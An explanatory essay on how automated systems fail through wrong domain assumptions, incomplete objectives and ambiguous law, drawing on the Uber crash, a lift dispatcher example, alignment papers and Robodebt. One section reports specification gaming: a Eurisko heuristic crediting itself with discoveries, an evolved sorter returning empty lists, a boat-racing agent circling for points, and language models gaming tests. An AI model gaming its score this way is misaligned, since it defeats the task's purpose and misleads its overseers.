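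| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
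| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB does not separate the learned parts of the system from the hand-written ones. Recognising objects from laser, radar and camera data is usually the job of learned components, so the changing classifications probably came from one. The predicted paths depended on rules that look like decisions by engineers:

- The system normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along it. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary.
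- It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crossing. It could still predict such a path from a pedestrian's movement, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.
- Whenever an object's classification changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

The woman walked across the road for more than five seconds, but each time the system reclassified her, it treated her as an object it had never seen before. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Another rule then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system was designed to brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

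Both kinds of component contributed. If the system had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted her path even under the existing rules. If the rules had kept her earlier positions, the wrong classifications would have mattered much less. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and removed the one-second delay. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash data through this newer software and reported that it would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. But this was Uber's own simulation, and the new version contained other changes, so the result does not show how much the rules alone contributed.

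As with Ariane, people already knew the fact that the software lacked. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing the road where there was no pedestrian crossing and were trained to expect it. The company relied on the operator in the driving seat to deal with what the software could not, so one of the system's domain assumptions was that she would watch the road. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

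### How often the written world is wrong

Investigators choose which accidents to study by how serious they are, so a few famous cases do not show how common such errors are. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) provides better evidence because it examined 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, before either was in use. Lutz classified 87 of the errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

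Lutz distinguished three kinds of software faults: internal faults within one part of the software, interface faults between that part and other parts or hardware, and functional faults, where the software did the wrong thing or did it under the wrong conditions. Few were internal. Most of the safety-related functional faults occurred because developers had missed or misunderstood a requirement, about six in ten on Voyager and eight in ten on Galileo. Interface faults most often occurred because developers had misunderstood the hardware, for example by making a wrong assumption about the initial state of a relay.

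Lutz studied errors from a late stage of testing, after earlier tests had presumably removed many simpler mistakes, so these figures do not mean that programmers rarely make coding errors. They suggest that mistakes about what the software should do, and about the equipment around it, are more likely than coding errors to go unnoticed until that stage. The engineers found all of these errors before launch, which counts in favour of their methods.

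*Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2003) used a database of anomaly reports to study how problems in flight led to changes in the requirements of seven spacecraft, including Galileo and Cassini. The original requirements had rarely been incorrect. Most changes added new requirements, either to handle a rare event or to compensate for hardware that had failed or had unexpected limits. The study was small, and spacecraft are unusual in having hardware that nobody can repair. But it suggests that a description of the world can be accurate at launch and still need additions years later.

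Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, concluded that engineers keep discovering requirements for many complex systems after deployment. Practitioners report related problems in ordinary software projects. In a survey of 228 companies in ten countries, published in 2017, Daniel Méndez Fernández and colleagues found that respondents most often named incomplete or hidden requirements as a problem. The survey is evidence of what practitioners find difficult rather than a count of faults.

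### Making the world fit the model

Engineers don't have to describe everything that might happen if they can prevent most of it from happening. A factory robot can work behind a fence and stop when someone opens the gate, so its engineers can assume that nobody is within its reach while it is running. Paris Métro line 14 has doors along the platform edge, so its driverless trains rarely have to deal with people on the track.

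This works well where one organisation controls the site and stopping the robot is safe. But a fence costs money, takes up space, and prevents the robot from working alongside people. It also depends on assumptions that can fail, since someone may disable the gate, and technicians have to go inside to repair or reprogram the robot. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, warns that many robot accidents happen during this kind of non-routine work.

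Stating the limits on where a system may operate takes less work than fencing it in, but people then have to follow those limits. The Ariane inquiry board recommended making all restrictions on the use of equipment explicit. Doing so could well have prevented the loss of the rocket, because engineers would have had months to compare the unit's limits with the new trajectory. The pilots in Warsaw had only minutes to compare the wind with the tailwind limit in their manual. The airport's wind reports were out of date, and the crew did not react to the cockpit display that showed the wind.

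Uber also restricted its system to routes the company had mapped, and the rules for testing in Tempe excluded speeds above 45 mph, heavy rain and snow. The crash happened within all of these limits. Uber could not force pedestrians to stay off the road between crossings. Signs on the central strip directed people to use the crosswalk, but the strip also had brick paving that looked like a path.

When Uber resumed tests on public roads nine months later, it kept to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh offices and a top speed of 25 mph. The Tempe route had been 11.2 miles long. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph but only 9 metres from 25 mph, so the lower limit made a late detection much less dangerous. But a taxi restricted to that loop and speed would be of little use to most passengers.

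The owner of the lifts could make a similar trade by sending removal firms to a separate goods lift and sounding an alarm when someone holds a door. The six-second assumption would then be true more often, but it would also become a rule that passengers have to follow. The alarm would sound for someone on crutches who needs ten seconds to get through the doors.

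## Can a written objective capture what the designers want?

Engineers who knew exactly how long every stop takes would still have to decide what makes one way of running the lifts better than another. They can put that decision into the program either by writing down what the cars should do or by defining a score and letting the program search for the behaviour that scores best.

### Rules and objectives

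Lines 7 and 8 of the dispatcher are rules about behaviour, which set when a car turns round or returns to the lobby. Line 5 is an objective. To apply it, the program lists the possible actions, predicts a score for each and performs the best one, and *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) describes reward maximisers in general the same way. The dispatcher has only three possible actions, one for each car, so an engineer can still work out the result by hand.

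Suppose the engineers delete lines 6 to 8 and let a search program choose any sequence of stops. The program tests thousands of policies on a simulated day and keeps the one with the lowest mean wait. The engineers have written the goal but none of the actions. LaCroix and Bengio (2020) point out in *Learning from Learning Machines* that an objective leaves open how the system achieves it. This freedom makes search attractive, but line 7 also gave passengers a protection that line 5 does not include. It made every car go to the end of its stops and come back, so nobody waited longer than 106 seconds when the domain assumptions were true. Without that rule, a policy can ignore a landing for as long as doing so improves the mean.

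Engineers can also combine the two methods. In Holtman's example, a program that chooses advertisements first uses an expert system to remove the illegal options, such as showing gambling advertisements to minors, and then picks the most profitable of the rest. The engineers could similarly remove every policy that makes someone wait more than 120 seconds and search only among the others.

### What a waiting-time formula decides

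Imagine that the search finds two policies for a busy hour with 100 callers. Under policy A, 95 callers wait 20 seconds and 5 callers, all on floor 8, wait 400 seconds. Under policy B, everyone waits 45 seconds. The mean wait under policy A is

(95 × 20 + 5 × 400)/100 = 39 seconds,

so an engineer who minimises the mean will get policy A. If she minimises the mean of the squared waits instead, policy A scores

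(95 × 20² + 5 × 400²)/100 = 8,380,

while policy B scores 45² = 2,025, and she will get policy B.

| Score to minimise | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 39 | 45 | A |
| Mean squared wait | 8,380 | 2,025 | B |
| Callers who wait more than 120 seconds | 5 | 0 | B |
| Callers who wait more than 30 seconds | 5 | 100 | A |

Lift engineers have used all three kinds of score, and each contains a judgement about fairness. One wait of 400 seconds counts as much as 20 waits of 20 seconds in the mean, and as much as 400 of them in the squared score. If an engineer raised the waits to the power of 1.16, the two policies would score almost equally. She cannot find the right power by measuring the building, because the choice depends on how much longer 95 people should wait to spare five people a very long wait. She could ask the passengers, but those on floor 8 would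 probably give a different answer from those on floor 2.

None of these scores depends on who waited, either. Policy A scores the same whether the five long waits fall on different people each day or on the same five people every day for a year, though most people would consider the second much less fair.

A limit of 120 seconds rules out policy A, but the search might then find a policy C instead of policy B. Under policy C, 95 callers wait 36 seconds and the five on floor 8 wait 119 seconds. The mean wait is about 40 seconds, so policy C beats policy B while just meeting the limit. LaCroix and Bengio argue that this is typical of optimisation under explicit limits. If a linear problem has a best solution, at least one lies on the boundary of the limits, though this isn't true of every kind of problem. Small mistakes in a limit therefore matter more when a program is optimising against it.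 If the engineers' timer stops when the car arrives and the doors take another 3 seconds to open, the callers on floor 8 actually wait 122 seconds. Policy B would have stayed well within the limit despite that mistake.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares writing an objective for an AI system to writing a contract. In economics, a complete contract would specify what the worker or supplier receives for every action in every possible circumstance. Real contracts almost never do this. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the buyer does not mean to pay for rotten peas, and neither side means to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

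Economists have several explanations for these gaps, and most of them apply to the lifts as well.

| Why contracts leave gaps | Counterpart in the lift's objective |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the circumstance | Nobody thought of a wheelchair user who finds every car full |
| Thinking and drafting cost too much | The engineers know that people hold doors but decide not to model it |
| A court could not observe or verify the facts | The lift has no sensor that identifies passengers |
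| The parties plan to renegotiate later | The owner plans to adjust the formula after the first year |
| The parties hide information to get better terms | None, because nobody bargains with the dispatcher |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They argue by analogy, so the strength of their argument depends on how much an AI system resembles a person with a contract.

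Contracts between people work despite their gaps because courts and customs supply implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier work, in which a robot earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward does not mention vases. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that a court might make her pay for it, that her employer might fire her and that she would feel ashamed. She can also tell when the usual rule does not apply, for instance if the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need and there is no time to go around. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all these norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose building systems that can consult outside norms, as the worker does.

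The analogy is weaker for a system with few possible actions. A worker's contract needs implied terms because she could do thousands of things it does not mention. The dispatcher can only send one of three cars, so it will never break a vase, and its designers can check what could go wrong with each type of action. It also has no interests of its own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge this difference but still recommend treating a system as a strategic player whenever its objective differs from what people want. That may be useful for a system that can influence its supervisors, but it does not help explain a program that compares three costs.

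But when the dispatcher's objective does leave something out, nothing makes up for the omission while the program is running. Lift attendants once did this by using common sense.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong rewards for those parts can lead to worse work overall. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may neglect creative problem-solving, and a fixed salary may work better. The same problem can arise with lifts if the search program can also choose how long the doors stay open. Closing them sooner lowers the mean wait, which the engineers can measure easily, but makes it harder for slow walkers to get in, which they do not measure. The engineers might do better to set the door time themselves.

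### What happens to the things an objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of the problem with the doors. They describe the world as a list of attributes, each with a numerical value and a minimum. People care about all the attributes, but the objective mentions only some of them. The proof needs these assumptions:

- More of any attribute is always better for people, and more of any mentioned attribute always raises the score.
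- The attributes compete for limited resources, so having less of one makes room for more of another.
- The system keeps going until its score is as high as possible, or keeps raising it without limit if there is no highest score.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final. In the lift, the search would shorten the door time to the minimum the motor allows.

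This might be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. But the system will eventually push overall value for people below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In their second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is true of every incomplete objective exactly when, for every level, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. In plain words, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than the given level.

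Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7, that none of the four can fall below 0, and that the system raises revenue and engagement equally.

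| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while overall value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Designers who checked the results halfway would have had good reason to think their objective was working. The loss stops at 14.1 only because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. The second theorem concerns cases where both could keep falling and keep freeing resources for revenue.

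In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the objective as conditions change. At the start, revenue and engagement are scarce, so raising them is worth the resulting loss of diversity and well-being. Past the midpoint, it no longer is, and the designers should stop the system or give it a different objective. One peer reviewer objected that choosing the right attributes at each stage requires knowing people's true values, and that designers who knew these could write them into the objective. This is a fair criticism of the proof, but in practice it is often easier to notice that a community has become unhappy than to say in advance what its happiness consists of.

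Another reviewer rejected the whole set-up because engineers build AI systems for specific, limited tasks and test whether each objective gives acceptable results. That is a good objection in the case of the eight-line dispatcher, which chooses among three cars, cannot change the door time, and is limited by line 7 in how long it can leave anyone waiting. The first assumption is also false for door time, because doors that stay open for five minutes help nobody. A drug-dose checker that only compares a dose with a limit has nothing to maximise, so the theorems do not apply to it.

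But a narrow task does not always protect people in this way. The website's ranking program has a single task, yet it chooses among an enormous number of rankings and affects much of what its users see. Similarly, if a hand-written program schedules nurses' shifts to minimise wages and its objective leaves out sleep, it will cut the rest between two shifts whenever that saves money, down to the legal minimum (generally 11 hours in the European Union). The theorems are therefore relevant to a narrow system if it controls something people value, its objective leaves that thing out, and it has enough options to trade it away.

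### Early cases of exploited scores

A search can also raise its score in ways that defeat the score's purpose. Researchers have known about this since at least the early 1980s, when Douglas Lenat was working on Eurisko, a program that looked for new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains that the program stored a number for each concept's worth and a record of who had created it. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes how both worked when Eurisko designed fleets for a war game. A weapon's worth started at 500 and could rise to 1,000 if the weapon proved useful. At first Lenat was the creator of every concept, but heuristics soon began to create concepts and be recorded as their creators.

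One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat's team found that it waited until the program made a valuable discovery and then added its own name to the list of discoverers. According to the online forum LessWrong, this would make Eurisko use the heuristic more often. Lenat had written the scoring system by hand, and it measured what it was supposed to until something in the program could edit the records. He found such tricks hard to prevent because the heuristics could alter most of Eurisko's code, and he eventually stopped them from changing a small part of it.

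Other cases come from evolutionary computation, where a researcher writes a scoring rule called a fitness function, and software repeatedly copies the highest-scoring candidates with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in this field. In one, researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program and scored each candidate by whether the numbers in its output were in order. The winning program always returned an empty list, which passed the test without any sorting because it contained nothing out of order.

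A later example involved a learning system with a hand-written score. In 2016, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount that the program went in circles, hitting targets that earned points, and never finished the race.

These cases do not show how often such failures happen. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and researchers are more likely to remember surprising results than ordinary ones. Nobody was harmed, and the sorting test is easy to correct once someone has seen the empty list. Lehman and colleagues also warn that people overestimate how predictable a result was once they know it, which is a reason for caution when judging whether a designer should have foreseen an exploit.

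Researchers have since caught language models gaming their tests too, but the dispatcher could not do this, because sending a car does not change how the program measures waits. If the engineers also let the search program switch off the call lights, and if a wait was recorded as over when the light went out, the program could reduce the mean recorded wait to almost nothing without moving a car.

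### One user or thousands of cases

Under policy A, a caller who does not know which floor she will be on has a 95% chance of waiting 20 seconds and a 5% chance of waiting 400. She may prefer the certain 45 seconds of policy B, while the building's owner, who adds up thousands of waits, gets less total waiting from policy A. Her preference may be partly because a long wait is disproportionately bad, which squaring the waits accounts for. But people sometimes prefer a certain outcome even when each additional unit, such as a second of waiting, matters equally to them.

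Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes an automated rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The standard method in AI is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total. If every life counts equally, the first accident scores 1 and the second scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the program sends the team to the second. Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

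But refusing the gamble seems unreasonably cautious if a designer's program will make the choice 100 times. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average, and Thoma calculates that the gambles have a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

Her other example is a self-driving car approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. The car's passenger is safe whatever the car does.

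| Action | Risk in one case | Expected deaths in one case | Expected deaths in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.3% chance of killing one person | 0.003 | 300 |
| Change lanes | 0.1% chance of killing two people | 0.002 | 200 |

A driver might stay in her lane to rule out killing two people. But across a manufacturer's 100,000 such cases, changing lanes would almost certainly kill fewer people than staying, with only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

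A machine that is not itself responsible acts on somebody's behalf, and designers have to decide whose. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. If the machine acts for the user, designers should let it be cautious about risk, perhaps with a setting she can adjust, but if it acts for the designers or a regulator, it should be neutral about risk. Cautious self-driving cars would almost certainly kill more people in total, while risk-neutral ones would impose decisions on users in matters that people used to settle for themselves. Sharing responsibility also becomes harder, because it seems unfair to blame users for a choice that is reasonable only from the designers' position, or to blame designers for one that is reasonable only from the user's. Engineers who maximise expected value have adopted the designers' position, and Thoma says that few of them acknowledge this.

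The case for following the user's attitude to risk is weaker when the risk falls on other people. In the lane example, the user is in no danger, so it is unclear why her attitude should determine how many strangers die. The case is stronger for the lift, where the caller would be risking her own time.

The designer's argument also depends on how many cases there are and how much better the gamble is. Thoma mentions a version of the rescue example in which the gamble has a 34% chance of saving three people, so it saves 1.02 people on average. Over 100 cases, the gamble would still have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the certain rescue. Reducing that chance to 1% would take roughly 27,000 cases.

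Thoma's calculations also assume that the cases are independent and that the program's probabilities are correct. But copies of a program share its mistakes, just as Ariane 5's backup unit failed in the same way as the active one. If the real chance of a fatal crash after changing lanes were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, every car would still change lanes, killing about 400 people in 100,000 cases, 100 more than if they had all stayed in lane.

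## Do programmers turn the same law into the same program?

An engineer who chooses between minimising the mean wait and the mean squared wait has to judge for herself what is fair. Someone who automates a law seems to have an easier task, because legislators have already debated the values and written down what they agreed. Programmers who turn the same law into programs that give the same answers may only be passing on the legislators' values, but if the answers differ, some of the programs' behaviour must come from the programmers.

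### Rules, standards and open texture

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A 30 mph speed limit is a rule, because legislators decide what it requires before anyone drives. With a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", a court decides what was required after a crash. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that, because of this difference in timing, rules take more work to write but less to apply, so a rule makes sense for something that happens thousands of times a day.

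Rules also seem easier to program. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) describes Harry Surden's influential version of this idea, which holds that software can model an area of law if officials have little room to reach different conclusions. On this view, income tax is a good candidate for automation but criminal law is a poor one, because courts have to judge how culpable people are.

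The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that it can be unclear whether a rule applies to a particular case. In 1958 he imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule obviously bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart later called this "open texture" and gave two reasons for it. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park. When a child turns up with an electric toy car, the definition of "vehicle" does not settle the matter, and someone has to decide for the first time whether a little quiet matters more than the child's fun.

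Lon Fuller replied that even apparently clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. For example, a rule banning vehicles from a park was probably not meant to exclude a working military truck that veterans want to put on a pedestal there as a memorial, even though the truck is certainly a vehicle.

A park keeper can wait until the truck or the toy car arrives before deciding whether to let it in, but a programmer who automates the gate has to decide beforehand. If she writes "refuse anything with a motor", the gate will turn away electric wheelchairs and let in horse-drawn carts. The legislators may never have considered either case, but the gate will keep applying her rule until someone changes the program.

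### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit has much less open texture than a ban on vehicles, since both the limit and the car's speed are numbers. In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested whether programmers would agree about how to enforce one. They described the experiment in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They received speeds recorded by the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a realistic set of speed limits that the researchers compiled by hand. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked and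 the researchers also explained aloud. The students had two weeks to write their programs.

Fifty-two programmers, each working alone, wrote programs to count violations and issue mock tickets for the same hour-long commute. The Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every speed reading above the limit. A later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), puts the upper end at more than 500 tickets for a typical driver in a one-hour trip. On any given day, there were at most two police cars on that route, and often none.

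Suppose, for example, that the limit is 30 mph and the car records its speed once a second. The driver goes 33 mph for 40 seconds, slows to 29 mph for 2 seconds, and then goes 33 mph for another 20 seconds.

| What the programmer decides | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit is an offence | 60 |
| Every unbroken stretch above the limit is an offence | 2 |
| A dip of less than 5 seconds does not end an offence | 1 |
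| Drivers may exceed the limit by up to 5 mph | 0 |

All four programmers agree about what 30 mph means and how fast the car went, but they disagree about what counts as one offence and how much speeding to tolerate. The people who wrote speed limits rarely had to define one offence, because an officer with a speed gun usually took one reading and wrote one ticket. They left tolerance to the police, who commonly ignore the first 5 to 10 mph over the limit. The experiment also showed a practical reason for some tolerance, since on hilly roads the car went over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it.

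The range from none to more than 500 exaggerates how much programmers given the same task would disagree, because the researchers gave the groups different instructions. The students also had no legal training. Even so, a law with a number in it left room for surprisingly different programs.

Shay and colleagues concluded that programmers' interpretations could vary widely unless a legislature or police force took precautions, such as writing a software specification and testing programs rigorously. A specification can define what counts as a single offence and set a tolerance, so programs that follow it should issue much the same tickets. But whoever writes the specification has to choose the tolerance. A writer who sets it at 5 mph has decided how strictly to punish speeding, a decision legislators had left to each officer.

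### Fifteen tools for one statute

Escher and colleagues studied a law that is partly clear and partly vague. In the United States, bankruptcy cancels many of a person's debts, but federal law makes exceptions. The excerpt they used covers debts from fraud and similar wrongdoing, child support and other family payments, and student loans. A court can still cancel student loans if repayment would cause "undue hardship".

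Courts agree on how the exceptions fit together. They treat each debt separately, so a person who owes both child support and medical bills can still have the medical bills cancelled. But the term "undue hardship" is vague, and judges have to decide what it means in each case.

Fifteen teams had up to five hours to build web tools that ask about a person's debts and predict whether the excerpt applies. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. To measure how well the tools matched the law, the researchers recorded every path through each tool and tested the tool on hypothetical debtors with different combinations of debts.

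Only two of the fifteen tools gave correct and complete advice on the clear part. One came from the nine teams without a lawyer and the other from the six teams with one. The groups are too small to show whether having a lawyer helps a little, but five of the six teams with a lawyer still built tools that gave incorrect or incomplete advice on this part.

The computer scientists tended to treat the text of the law as sufficient. They spent a median of 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. One looked up "dependents" and found the definition from tax law, which differs from the one in bankruptcy law. Several teams concluded that people guilty of fraud could escape their debts by taking out a student loan. One programmer said this did not seem right but was what the text seemed to mean.

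The law students understood the excerpt better but had trouble explaining it. One told his partner that if the answer to the first question was yes, "the section applies and we're done". A tool built that way would tell someone with two kinds of debt about only one of them. In half of the mixed teams, the law student did not help test the tool, so nobody who knew the law checked whether the program followed it.

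"Undue hardship" raised a different difficulty because courts do not all test for it in the same way. In most of the country, judges use the Brunner test, which requires debtors to prove that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this situation is likely to last, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. Judges in two federal circuits instead weigh all the circumstances, which is more lenient. Someone who is poor and likely to remain so, but who never tried to repay, fails the Brunner test but might pass the other. A tool that applied the law correctly would therefore have to ask where the person lives, although a programmer could not learn this from the statute's text. Most of the tools made the law look stricter than it is.

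These were students working for an afternoon, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long experience, such as the makers of tax software. But government systems have contained similar mistakes. One in Colorado asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that was not in the law. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes American benefits systems that programmers had written incorrect rules into, more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose. Some of these systems cut people's benefits without explanation.

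### How much agreement helps

In an Australian experiment, participants who all had legal training spent two weeks independently encoding small parts of the Copyright Act 1968, and researchers compared how similar their rules were. *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) reports that the encodings became more similar when participants first agreed on key legal terms (called "atoms"). The researchers introduced this step in the second week, according to the conference account *ICAIL 2021*. The final version of the study, published in 2024, found that checking the code against programming conventions also made the encodings much more similar, but that difficulties of interpretation remained.

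Similarity is a different measure from the one Escher and colleagues used. Two encodings can look different and give the same answer in every case, and coders who agree on a mistaken term will all make the same mistake. Agreed terms can also hide a disagreement. Under the Act, copying a substantial part of a work can infringe copyright. If every coder writes an atom called "copies a substantial part", their programs will match. But somebody will have to enter yes or no, and two people looking at the same four bars of a song may enter different answers.

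Language models can also turn legal text into code. In 2025, Georgetown University's Beeck Center tried this with the rules for food assistance and Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The results were better when the prompts were detailed and the policy logic was simple, and the Center concluded that people had to review the output. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock and colleagues, 2025) asked models to calculate tax returns directly instead of writing code, and even the best models got more than two-thirds of a set of simplified returns wrong. Models have improved a lot since then, so that error rate is probably out of date. Tax returns also have correct answers to check against. With a vague term like "undue hardship", even a model that never made a coding mistake would have to choose which test to apply.

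### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong because it used average earnings where the law called for actual fortnightly earnings, not because the law was vague or the code contained a mistake. Social security law bases many benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office usually held only a total for the year or for a longer period of employment. From 2015 the government compared these totals with what people had reported to the benefits agency, and from 2016 it automated much of the process. If someone did not supply fortnightly figures, the system divided the total evenly across the period and calculated a debt from the average.

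This works only if a person earns about the same every fortnight. Suppose, with simplified figures, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. A shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She has no income in those fortnights, so she correctly receives

13 × 500 = A$6,500.

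Her income for the year is A$26,000. Spread over 26 fortnights, it comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, at which the benefit would be only

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

The system would calculate her entitlement as 13 × 50 = A$650 and bill her for the other A$5,850, even though she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Officials had used averaging before, but they often checked with employers first. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

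In 2023, a Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The law required evidence of what people had earned in particular fortnights, and an average alone did not provide it. The commission also found that government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began.

The software could satisfy its specification and still produce false debts, because the domain assumption that people earn steady incomes was wrong. It was especially wrong for people on benefits, many of whom moved in and out of casual work.

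Escher and colleagues cite assessments that attribute the scheme's haphazard design to a wish to be tough on welfare and reduce spending. The designers could have followed the standards that lawyers and officials had presented, but they preferred a design that saved money, so the main problem was not that programmers misread a statute.

Parliament could have tried to amend the law to allow averaging. If it had succeeded, the law, the specification and the code would all have agreed, and the shop worker would still have received a demand for A$5,850. Many people would have called that demand unjust even though they understood the law correctly.

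### What better drafting can settle

People can therefore disagree about what an automated law's words mean, as when a programmer thinks a student loan cancels a debt for fraud, or about what the law should require. The Uehiro Centre makes a similar distinction between an algorithm that gets something factually wrong and one that leaves out discretion people would prefer to keep. Better drafting can resolve much of the disagreement about meaning. If residents want drivers punished for going 1 mph over the limit and commuters want a tolerance of 10, a council can write either figure into a specification and the 52 programs will then give the same results, but the residents and commuters will still disagree about what the law should require.

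The two are hard to separate in practice, because people often discover that they want different things only when they try to make the wording precise. This is a reason to make it precise early. Law Practice Today's *Rules as Code* describes an approach of the same name, in which governments draft legislation in ordinary language and in code at the same time. Drafters who had to program a speed limit would soon notice that they had not defined what counts as one offence. They could then ask the legislators, who have the authority to decide, whereas the programmers at West Point had to guess.

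A less ambitious version leaves the law in words but makes its structure explicit. *Loophole* (2023), CALC's journal for people who draft legislation, describes a project in Jersey to make the logical structure of draft provisions machine-readable. Such markup could have shown the bankruptcy teams that the exception for undue hardship applies only to student loans, though it would not have defined how much hardship counts as undue.

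*When logic lays down the law* (2018) goes further and proposes that logicians write the legal text itself, but only where removing ambiguity is both possible and desirable. It is not always desirable. If legislators replaced "undue hardship" with an income limit, every programmer would encode it the same way. But someone just above the limit with a severely ill child would then get no relief, even though a judge would probably have considered her case strong. Like the gaps in a contract, a vague term lets people deal with circumstances nobody foresaw.

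Publishing the code is another remedy. Many automated legal systems are closed to outsiders, and *The Automated Administrative State* notes that people struggled to challenge decisions because the systems kept no record of the reasons for them. If the code were public, a welfare lawyer could find the question about beggars in minutes. But publicity only helps if someone with the power to change the rule responds. Newspapers and Australia's ombudsman had publicly described Robodebt's averaging by early 2017, and that year a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government kept using it until November 2019.

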